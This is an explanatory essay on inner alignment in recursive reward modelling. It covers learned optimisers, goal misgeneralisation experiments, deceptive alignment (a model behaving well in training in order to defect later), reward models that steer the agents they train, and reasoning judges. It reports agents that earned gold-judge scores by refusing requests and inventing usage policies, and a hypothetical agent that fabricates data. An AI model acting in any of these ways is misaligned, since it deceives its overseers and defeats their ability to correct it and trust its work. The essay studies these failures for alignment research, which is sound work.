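More informative training data may not help either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and a reward that depends only on the lamp. The data do show that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives only after the delay. But training selects agents by how well they behave, and an agent that aims to press the button behaves exactly like one that aims to turn on the lamp, so training doesn't favor either.

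### What counts as optimising

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

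A lookup table that lists the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without being an optimiser, because it retrieves each move without comparing it to others. The search needed to fill in the table is already over. Hubinger and colleagues hold that, for the same reason, a model that learns the right output for each input separately can never be a learned optimiser.

A thermostat comes closer to being an optimiser, since it has a target temperature and acts to reach it. But an ordinary thermostat only applies the rule of turning on the heating when the room is too cold. It doesn't predict the results of several actions and pick the best. A controller that simulated ten heating schedules and chose the one that kept the room closest to the target would be an optimiser.

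A conventional chess engine is an optimiser, because it searches through sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Programmers wrote that search, so the engine isn't a *learned* optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. That network would be a learned optimiser, and its programmers might not know that it was.

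The complete table, the engine and the network could all play the same moves, so watching them play wouldn't reveal which of them search. The difference matters in situations nobody prepared for, because a table with a missing entry gives no move, while a search can find a new one that serves whatever objective it uses.

The definition is less helpful for messier systems, such as a network that compares two options in one part and applies fixed rules everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

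### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when search pays off. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total, and tasks come in N kinds that each require completely different behaviour. Training can spend its bits on habits for particular kinds of task or on a general search procedure. A procedure that contributes x bits to every task costs f(x) bits to build, so each kind of task benefits from

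(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Habits have to share the training effort among all N kinds, but the search works at full strength on whichever task the agent faces. Suppose that each bit of search costs 50 bits to build. With 10 kinds of task, those 50 bits could instead have provided 5 bits of habit for each kind, so search is a bad bargain. With 1,000 kinds, they could have provided only 0.05 bits each, and search is far better.

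This is a toy model, as its inventors say, and in practice the same habits work on many overlapping tasks. But it suggests that learned optimisers become more likely at higher levels of recursive reward modelling. A1 checks single statistical analyses, many of them similar, while A3 faces research questions that are mostly new. A3 also benefits from predicting how people will judge its papers. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network that models how people plan can reuse the same machinery to make its own plans.

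"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests keeping tasks narrow to make learned optimisers less likely to arise. This is hard to combine with recursive reward modelling, which is meant to reach broader tasks at each level.

### Proxy alignment

A learned optimiser is *proxy aligned* if its own objective differs from the base objective but the two rise together in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose base objective is a clean floor.

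One version of the robot aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It does well in training because a clean floor is a side effect of sweeping. Later it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another version aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training it cleans the floor as a means to that objective, because the floor is the easiest source of dust. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

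A false belief can also hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that aims to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. More knowledge could therefore make a seemingly safe agent less safe.

Proxies can be easier to learn than the base objective because they save computation. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people avoid pain without calculating its effect on their descendants. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect their chances of having children twenty years later. An engineer who penalises long computations may get fewer learned optimisers, but those that do appear are therefore more likely to pursue a simple proxy.

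### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Researchers cannot easily read a network's objective directly, but they can test what its behaviour achieves when two possible goals would require different actions. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations.

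Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward in the game, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same behaviour. The experimenters then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

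The reward was correct throughout, and the agent had seen a great variety of levels, but the coin's position had not varied. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, but this doesn't necessarily mean they valued the coin a little. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an advantage of 3.63% for a standard agent in a replication, and suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The same paper reports that another agent, which kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there, generalised to the right goal.

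Langosco and colleagues also examined the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the acting part had learned to move right. Even with a perfect reward model, then, a proxy may enter in at least two places, when the critic learns to estimate future reward and when the acting part learns from that estimate.

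A proxy need not match the reward perfectly in training. In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was usually worthwhile. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

None of this requires a learned optimiser. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate one, and the agent could have run to the right by habit. Their formal definition instead compares how likely it is that a path comes from something seeking a reward or from a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the goal-seeking explanation received a probability of 99.99% for a path to the goal's former location, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes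 intractable in larger environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it also applies outside reinforcement learning. The model must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal. They explicitly don't require the model to represent this goal. In one of their examples, a language model saw ten worked problems, each with two unknown variables, and learned to ask for their values. Given "6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?" They attribute to it the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which fits the behaviour but would be a stretch to call an aim.

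### Agents that change their own situation

In CoinRun, the experimenters created the new situation by moving the coin, but Shah and colleagues show that an agent can also create one itself. One of their agents earned reward by collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into it. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so concentrating on shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included the period after the monsters were gone, behaved almost the same as agents trained on 200-step episodes.

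Their tree-chopping experiment suggests a more worrying problem with online feedback, which is that correct feedback can come too late. The agent learned continuously, with a correct reward for each tree it cut down. Trees grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment, and it received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover because none would grow back.

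Low reward doesn't necessarily make a trained agent change its behaviour. In one experiment, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent could observe its own rewards, but it kept following the bot and accumulated negative rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made the result worse. If engineers keep a perfect reward model running after training, they can at least notice such a failure, because the scores fall.

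### Deceptive alignment

An agent that misgeneralises needn't know anything about its training. In *deceptive alignment*, a learned optimiser has a different objective of its own and behaves as its training requires because it expects this to serve that objective later. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

- The model's own objective extends beyond the next update of its parameters. Otherwise it has no reason to care what training turns it into.
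- The model understands that training selects for a certain objective, and has some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to hold back.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

They illustrate the incentive with a game of five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, the engineers' algorithm changes it into an agent that always goes to A. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it waits until training is over, but only once if it goes there immediately.

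The agent may have a reason to deceive even if it can't tell which episode it is in. If it goes to B with probability p each time, it expects to reach B

5p − 7p² + 3p³

times. Always going to A yields 0 and always going to B yields 1. The best choice is p = 5/9, or about 0.56, which yields about 1.13. (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61, but the rules as they state them lead to 5/9, and the difference in outcome is tiny.) So it would not be enough to make deployment look exactly like training. In this version, however, the agent still goes to B in most training runs, where engineers could see it.

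As a research agent, A3 could easily learn about reinforcement learning from the papers it reads, and could infer that its own training will end when engineers begin to use it as a helper. The condition about its objective is the least certain of the three. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates, though they consider such objectives more plausible if actions in one episode have lasting effects on the next.

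They also argue that more training would not necessarily solve the problem. As a deceptive model gets better at doing what training rewards, its own objective has less influence on its behaviour, so training does little to change that objective. However, a deceptive model has to use some of its computation to look for opportunities to defect. This could put it at a disadvantage against a model that simply pursues the base objective, although the disadvantage may be small on hard tasks. They call the analysis speculative, and it is better at showing that deception could be a stable result of training than at showing how likely it is.

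The three ways for A3 to fail under a perfect reward model call for different remedies:

| Failure | Scores in training | Behaviour later | Effect of more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning too little | Low | Weak papers | Usually helps |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations | Helps if it separates the two goals |
| Deceptive alignment | High | Pursuit of another aim once modification seems unlikely | May only teach the model what training rewards |

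### Evidence that trained networks plan

The theory of learned optimisers assumes that training can produce a network that searches. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of play. Its designers gave it memory and several rounds of computation per move, but no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts.

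They looked for plans with *probes*, which are very simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network's activity already encoded these facts and the probes weren't computing them themselves.

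Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples the network seemed to drop a short route that was blocked and find a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before acting, the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

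To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. They counted a change as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of a similar size.

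| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route: targeted / random change | Agent pushes the box the long way: targeted / random change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The results for walking are very strong. Those for boxes are weaker, especially in layer 1, but still well above those for random changes. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans reliably. I find this convincing evidence that the network plans. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is less direct, since much of it comes from individual examples.

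Learned search also doesn't seem to require a very advanced system. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, but this Sokoban agent's design dates from the same year.

An agent can plan without having a stable aim, however. The interventions changed the agent's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. Bush and colleagues didn't identify the criterion the network uses to evaluate plans, which corresponds to the model's own objective. They also didn't test whether this criterion would stay the same if boxes and targets were separated, as the coin and the end of the level were in CoinRun. The plans they found concern a single level, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent favours any outcome beyond it.

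It is also uncertain how far the result extends. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, and mention earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They note that reinforcement learning has produced language models, such as DeepSeek-R1, that correct themselves in their written reasoning. But that is behavioural evidence, about what a model writes, and they describe most work on reasoning in neural networks as also behavioural.

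### Myopia

A3 has to choose among experiments that nobody has tried, and if it can't compare them, it will probably be bad at research. To prevent inner misalignment, Hubinger therefore suggests checking the agent for *myopia* rather than making sure that it does no optimisation at all. A myopic agent may do any amount of search, as long as it ignores effects beyond a certain point.

Let v(i, t) be the value that the agent's own objective assigns to what happens at step t of episode i, and let T be the episode's last step.

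- An agent with *per-step myopia* chooses its action at step t to maximise v(i, t) alone.
- An agent with *per-episode myopia* maximises v(i, t) + v(i, t+1) + … + v(i, T), and gives no weight to later episodes.

For A3, an episode could run from receiving a research question to submitting the paper. Suppose A3 has a promising result and considers three ways to continue:

| Option | Value at this step | Value in the rest of the episode | Value in later episodes |
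|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the result immediately | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Run a pilot study first | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Save half the result for the next paper | 0 | 5 | 7 |

With per-step myopia, A3 writes up the result immediately, because 2 is the highest value at this step. With per-episode myopia, it runs the pilot study, which is worth 8 by the end of the episode. Without myopia, it saves half the result, for a total of 12.

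Per-step myopia is stricter than per-episode myopia and probably easier to verify, but it suits research poorly. If the reward model scores only finished papers, no step before the last receives any reward, so A3 has no reason to collect data. The reward model would have to score every step on its own merits, which Hubinger recognises as a potentially serious limitation. Per-step myopia would also rule out the long-run strategies that make reward modelling attractive. Per-episode myopia preserves those strategies within an episode, but Hubinger warns that it may be much less natural for a model and much harder to verify.

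Per-episode myopia would remove the first condition for deceptive alignment, provided that engineers update the agent only between episodes. In the game with two corners, a myopic agent that aims for B goes there in the first episode, and training corrects it. Its objective is as wrong as the deceptive agent's, but myopia makes the error visible while engineers can still fix it.

Myopia does little to prevent goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent could run past the coin even if it gave no weight to later episodes. Myopia also depends on where engineers draw the boundary between episodes. If A3's projects last for months and engineers update it along the way, an agent that optimises only for the current project still has an incentive to influence those updates. The tree-chopping agent's environment was never reset, so there was no natural boundary.

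Myopia has another purpose when there are several levels. Hubinger warns that without per-episode myopia, models might each value the final output differently and compete for control over it. A2 might then write its reviews to influence what A3 becomes, even if a perfect reward model had scored all its reviews in training.

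## Inner alignment of the reward model

The reward models in the three-level example are trained networks too, so each might have learned to pursue something other than its training objective of predicting human judgements. The third reward model is inner aligned if its score for a paper is its best prediction of the person's verdict, rather than a score chosen for some other purpose.

Hubinger suggests that the reward model should perform no optimisation at all. This is stricter than the myopia he suggests for the agent, which still allows the agent to search. He takes the condition from microscope AI, another proposal in his overview, in which engineers train a model purely to predict data and then study what it has learned. They halt if they find any search inside the model. A reward model that searched would fail this condition even if its objective were exactly right.

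With such a strict rule, nobody has to check whether the model has the right objective, because a model that doesn't search has none of its own. The rule also looks practical for a reward model, which only has to score a finished paper.

Hubinger doubts whether anyone can separate predicting from optimising. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person here?" probably runs some kind of optimisation. The third reward model has a similar question to answer, because working out which experiment the person would have thought best helps it predict whether they will approve of A3's experiment.

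### Two graders with the same accuracy

Suppose engineers test two candidates for the third reward model on 1,000 pairs of papers that the person has already compared. Each candidate matches the person's choice in 950 pairs.

The first grader makes a fixed mistake by adding a small bonus for neat tables, which leads it to judge 50 close comparisons wrongly. The second grader *steers*, meaning it chooses its scores partly for their effect on what A3 becomes. Suppose it aims to make its own future predictions accurate. The person's verdicts on formulaic papers are easy to predict, so it favours the formulaic paper in close comparisons. Hubinger mentions a similar incentive for helpers. One that isn't myopic might give simpler and less useful answers to make the person who consults it easier to predict.

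With the first grader, A3 learns to put neat tables in every paper. Every paper then receives the bonus for tables, so differences in score depend on quality again. A bonus without a ceiling, such as one for length, would keep rewarding longer papers. Online feedback can also shrink the table bonus.

With the second grader, A3's papers become formulaic. Once they all follow the same template, the grader rewards whatever else makes its verdicts predictable, such as safer research questions. New labels correct its scores for the papers they cover, but its scores on unlabelled papers can still push A3 towards predictability. The grader's measured accuracy rises because A3 is writing papers that are easier to grade.

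Accuracy on held-back judgements doesn't distinguish the two graders, partly because it ignores the direction of errors. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pairs set an original paper against a formulaic one, and that the person prefers each kind 100 times. Suppose also that each grader makes 50 errors, all on these pairs, and so scores 95%. A grader that makes all 50 errors in favour of formulaic papers will prefer them by 150 to 50, which pushes A3 strongly towards them. A grader that makes 25 errors each way will prefer each kind 100 times.

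Engineers could also check the direction of the errors, but this wouldn't show whether the grader has an aim, since a fixed bonus for formulaic papers would also produce a result of 150 to 50. A steering grader could even give every test paper the same score as a grader with a fixed mistake and differ only on papers unlike those in the test.

### Could a reward model become an optimiser?

The argument that a reward model could learn to search is that searching would help it predict hard judgements. If A3's paper contains a proof, the reward model will predict a careful person's verdict better if it looks for a counterexample itself. Training keeps whatever reduces prediction errors, so on hard papers it should favour a network that searches.

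Judging may, however, take very little search. Reward modelling assumes that evaluation is easier than production, and a network that has learned many signs of a weak paper may predict verdicts well without searching for counterexamples. This seems more plausible for the single analyses that A1 checks than for papers whose flaws are new.

The next premise is that a search needs a criterion for ranking its candidates, and that this criterion would be the reward model's own objective. That is true, but the criterion may be harmless. A search for a counterexample ranks candidates by whether they break the proof, not by how they affect A3's future. Similarly, a program that predicts a chess player's next move may search for good moves, but only to make its prediction. The argument needs a further step from searching for an answer to having an aim about the scores' effects, and this step looks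 like its weakest part. Hubinger cites an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that deceptive optimisation might appear in the limit of perfect prediction, but notes that it relies on a limit no computer can reach and that practical approximations could be completely fine.

The last premise is that training constrains the reward model's criterion only on the training data, as it does the agent's. A reward model whose goal is to predict the person's verdict may give every labelled paper the same score as one whose goal is to make future verdicts predictable.

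The main objection to this premise is that a grader trained on single judgements gains nothing in training from steering later ones. Suppose the reward is +1 when a verdict matches the person's and −1 when it doesn't, and the grader is right 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.6 per judgement. Suppose also that reversing its best guess on one pair would make A3 more formulaic, raising the grader's accuracy on later papers to 95% and its expected reward to 0.9. The reversal would reduce its expected reward on that pair by 1.2, but each later judgement would add 0.3, so its total expected reward would be higher from the fifth later judgement onwards.

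However, training credits each verdict only with its own reward instead of adding up rewards in this way, so it compares −0.6 with 0.6 and makes the reversal less likely. This separation is explicit in Group Relative Policy Optimization, which developers often use to train judges. The algorithm samples several verdicts on the same pair and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Later pairs don't affect that comparison.

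This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on how capable the grader is. It shows that training doesn't reward steering, but a trained grader might still steer, because training also doesn't remove steering that is confined to papers without labels. Something other than training would then have to produce the aim, and the argument includes no explanation of what that is.

Engineers could also bring back the missing incentive by accident. Suppose they train ten reward models, each alongside its own agent, and keep the reward model that makes the fewest errors at the end. By then, each reward model is scoring work from an agent that its own earlier scores have shaped. The engineers are therefore selecting partly for reward models that made their agents easy to predict, even though no single update rewarded this.

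### From scoring heads to judges that reason

When Hubinger wrote in 2020, a reward model was typically a language model with a *scoring head*, a small extra layer that turns the network's internal activity into one number. The model generated no text before scoring, so any search had to happen in a single pass through the network.

Many judges now write out an assessment before they give a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first obtained such judges by prompting, then by fine-tuning, and more recently by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the judge much like an agent, which tries different lines of reasoning and earns reward when its final verdict matches a known answer. Three examples are DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *RM-R1* (Chen,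 Li and colleagues, 2025) and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Judge | What it writes before the verdict | What earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own principles for the case, then a critique of the answers | Giving the best answer the highest score |
| RM-R1 | Its own solution to a maths or coding problem, or a weighted list of criteria for a chat answer | Picking the preferred answer |
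| J1 | Free reasoning, in which it learned to set criteria, write reference answers and recheck its work | Picking the better answer, including when the two answers swap places |

DeepSeek-GRM writes down the principles by which it will judge, so the criterion in the second premise is now partly visible. Liu, Wang and colleagues first tested whether such principles help an ordinary model. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores. They used the known answers to select those principles, so some of the gain may come from the answers rather than from better principles. Reinforcement learning similarly reinforces principles that lead to correct scores, whether or not the principles are good.

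Chen and colleagues treat the reward model "as if it is a policy model", meaning they train it like an agent. Their best model on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, judged 91.8% of the maths comparisons and 74.1% of the coding comparisons correctly, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. This supports the first premise, since the reward model solves maths and coding problems itself before it compares the answers.

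Whitehouse and colleagues used no human comparisons. They built 22,000 pairs of answers and knew in advance which answer in each pair was better. For example, they produced some of the worse answers by having a model answer a distorted version of the question. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 93.3% on RewardBench, another test of reward models, compared with 85.4% for its starting model.

All three judges earn reward for single cases, so the main objection applies to them in full. It applies less well to the judge in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, the paper describes replacing scoring-head reward models with a judge that writes out its assessment. The agent's own network serves as this judge and is trained for the role by reinforcement learning. The paper credits this approach with highly robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. An agent's training,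 unlike training on single judgements, can reward early actions for their later effects. If the network acquired an aim in its work as an agent, the same parameters would also produce its verdicts. Nothing in the paper suggests that this has happened.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning reward models as still under-explored for agents that, like A3, work over many steps.

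### What reasoning judges do to agents

Two experiments from 2026 trained agents with reasoning judges and with judges that answer directly. In both, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted its effect on the agent, but their results differed on which kind of judge is better.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's large language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some as reasoning judges and others as direct judges, which score without reasoning first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less on a fixed test than before. Agents trained with the direct judges earned more and more reward from those judges while their scores from the gold judge began to fall, but agents trained with the reasoning judges reached very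 high gold scores.

However, these agents had learned to get high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. This fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the default judge in a public benchmark. With such outputs, an agent with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Engineers would have needed the gold scores to notice that the direct judges had failed, but even with those scores they could have mistaken the reasoning judges' failure for success.

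In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, labelled the pairs they used to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-back pairs more often than the direct judges did. But when the judges were used to train agents, the gold judge scored the stories from agents trained with direct judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

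When the judge and the agent each had 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues rated the agents by Elo, which is calculated from wins and losses as in chess. The agent trained with the direct judge peaked at 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. That was below the 542 of an agent whose reasoning judge had not been trained. They also found that a reasoning judge taken from partway through its training could produce better agents than the finished, more accurate version.

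Raychev and colleagues point out that it matters where a judge disagrees with the gold judge as well as how often, as the 150-to-50 example above illustrates. They don't claim to have measured why the ranking reversed. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the direct judges by imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge also answers directly, which may have favoured judges of the same type.

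### What becomes of the no-optimisation condition

A judge that solves the problem, tries out criteria and rechecks its work is searching in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether it is also a learned optimiser, because much of the search happens in its written text, which may not reflect what the network computes internally. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always add much search. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the judges learned to reason by imitating the gold judge, and reinforcement learning mainly stopped them from producing badly formatted output. But Hubinger's condition excludes every kind of optimisation, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify that a judge meets it when the judge is accurate because it tries out solutions.

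Developers could keep the condition and go back to judges that answer directly. Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that this might do little harm in some tasks, and might even help. Someone would still have to inspect the network, because a judge that answers directly can search within a single pass.

The alternative is to let the judge search, provided that its criterion concerns only the current case. This per-step myopia suits judges much better than it suits A3, because each verdict is a complete task with its own reward. But engineers would have to find out what the judge is searching for. The stricter condition was attractive because they only had to establish that the judge wasn't searching.

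### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour text written by itself or by related models. To avoid this bias, Liu, Yu and colleagues ruled out Qwen3 as their gold judge, because they planned to fine-tune Qwen3 models as the smaller judges. This precaution doesn't show how large the bias would have been. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout, so a preference for related models could have affected their ranking. Their limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

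The invented usage policies come closest to a measurement here, but they show a weakness that related judges may share rather than a preference for one another. The small judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. The trick may have worked on all of them because they are related, or because it works on most language models.

A clear preference for related models would be evidence that a judge is biased, but not that it aims to favour them. A judge that overrates familiar phrasing will overrate its own family's writing, which it finds most familiar. The preference would be evidence of an aim if it depended on the consequences of the score. For example, the judge might score a related model's paper higher when the score decides which model the engineers keep than when nobody will use the score. A bias toward familiar phrasing alone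 would produce the same score in both cases.

None of this work reports a reward model that steers the agent it trains. Hubinger's concern is theoretical, and fixed flaws in the reward models are enough to explain every fault described here, from the invented policies to the judges that accept a single colon as a solution. This is only weak evidence that reward models don't steer, because the experiments measured the judges' accuracy and the agents' scores, and a reward model that steers its agent could do well on both.

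## Telling outer failures from inner failures

When an agent misbehaves, engineers see the behaviour first and have to work back to the cause. Suppose A3 submits a paper about 40 tissue samples. It measured only 12 of them and made up the other 28 values to resemble the real ones. The extra values cut the paper's margin of error almost in half and turn an unclear result into a clear one. At least four histories could lead to this paper:

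- *Bad scores.* A3 sometimes made up values during training. The reward model gave those papers high scores because their tables were complete, so A3 did it more often.
- *Wrong goal.* The reward model scored every training paper correctly. The best papers happened to have clear results, and A3 learned to aim for clear results. Honest measurements always produced them in training, but not this time.
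- *Both.* A3 learned to aim for clear results and began to make up values to get them. Correct scores would have discouraged this, but the reward model overrated some of the papers.
- *Neither.* In training, A3 could measure every sample, and it learned the habit of filling in every row of a table. This time a freezer broke down and ruined 28 samples, and A3 filled in their rows anyway.

Bad scores are an outer failure of A3, and a wrong goal is an inner failure. The broken freezer is harder to classify, because one could blame the reward model's training data for never including papers with ruined samples, or blame A3's training for producing an agent that generalised badly from good examples. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that people first have to decide what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. Until they do, the freezer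 case has no definite classification.

### Scoring the paper again

The simplest test is to run the reward model on the fabricated paper. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) gives several definitions, and this test follows from the first. When an agent behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment, the failure is outer if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high reward, and inner if it would give a low one. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure and counts as neither. Ngo also puts tampering in a separate category, because an agent that alters the machinery behind its reward can get a high reward for almost anything.

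The test is easy to run, because engineers can score any paper with the reward model. But a high score doesn't prove that scoring errors taught A3 to fabricate. If A3 never made up values during training, the reward model never scored a fabricated paper, and its error had no effect on A3. A low score is also inconclusive, because the reward model keeps learning alongside the agent, and the current version may give low scores to papers that an earlier version rewarded. To check, engineers would need saved copies of the reward model and a record of the scores it gave.

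That record allows a better version of the test, which looks at what training actually rewarded. *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (Shah, 2023) describes this approach, in which a failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly. For A3, experts would recheck a sample of high-scoring training papers for invented values. They may still miss well-hidden ones, which the reward model was also most likely to overrate.

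### Retraining with corrected scores

Finding some bad scores in the record doesn't establish that they caused the fabrication, so Ngo's next definition concerns causes. It classifies a failure by how much engineers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have made a big difference, and clearly inner if the network is so strongly biased towards the misbehaviour that it is very hard to prevent by changing rewards.

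To apply this to A3, engineers correct the scores that the experts found wrong and train a new A3 from the same starting point. Suppose the original A3 makes up values in 4% of test projects and the new one does so in 0.2%. This suggests that the bad scores contributed to the problem, but training runs also differ by chance. If several runs with the original scores range from 0.1% to 6%, a single corrected run at 0.2% is very weak evidence.

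Engineers also have to change only the scores. If they add projects with ruined samples at the same time, any improvement might come from the new projects. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, although the reward was already correct. Even with the same projects, A3 will write different papers once its scores change, so engineers can't keep the papers fixed.

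A successful correction may not identify a single cause either. In the history with both faults, correct scores would have prevented the fabrication, but more varied projects might also have prevented it by stopping A3 from learning to aim for clear results. If A3 is deceptively aligned, correcting the scores may only teach it where people check.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Ngo mentions techniques that attribute a model's outputs to particular training examples, which might give an estimate using less compute.

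### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar projects

Engineers can also give A3 some projects that resemble its training and others that don't, and count the fabrications in each group. If A3 often makes up values in familiar projects, it probably did so in training too, and the scores failed to discourage it. If it does so only in unfamiliar projects, bad generalisation is more likely. Ngo likewise expects outer failures to be more common when the test environment is like the training environment, and inner failures when it is very different.

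The pattern has exceptions. If the reward model rewarded small embellishments, such as rounding values in a convenient direction, A3 might generalise from these to inventing data. It might do this only in unfamiliar projects, even though the reward model's faulty scores started the habit.

This test also can't distinguish an agent with the wrong goal of getting clear results from one that fills in rows out of habit, since both behave well in familiar projects. Engineers can tell them apart using projects where the two agents would act differently. In one project, a freezer ruins 28 samples, but the other 12 already show a clear result. The agent that fills in rows will make up the missing values, while the agent that aims for clear results has little reason to. In another project, no samples are missing but the result is unclear. The agent that aims for clear results then has a reason to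 alter the data, while the other has no rows to fill in.

If every test works as intended, the results should look like this:

| History | Reward model's score for the paper | Effect of correcting only the scores | Fabrication in familiar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad scores | High | Large | Common |
| Wrong goal | Low | None, since the scores were right | Rare |
| Both | Probably high | Large | Common |
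| Neither | High or low | None | Rare |

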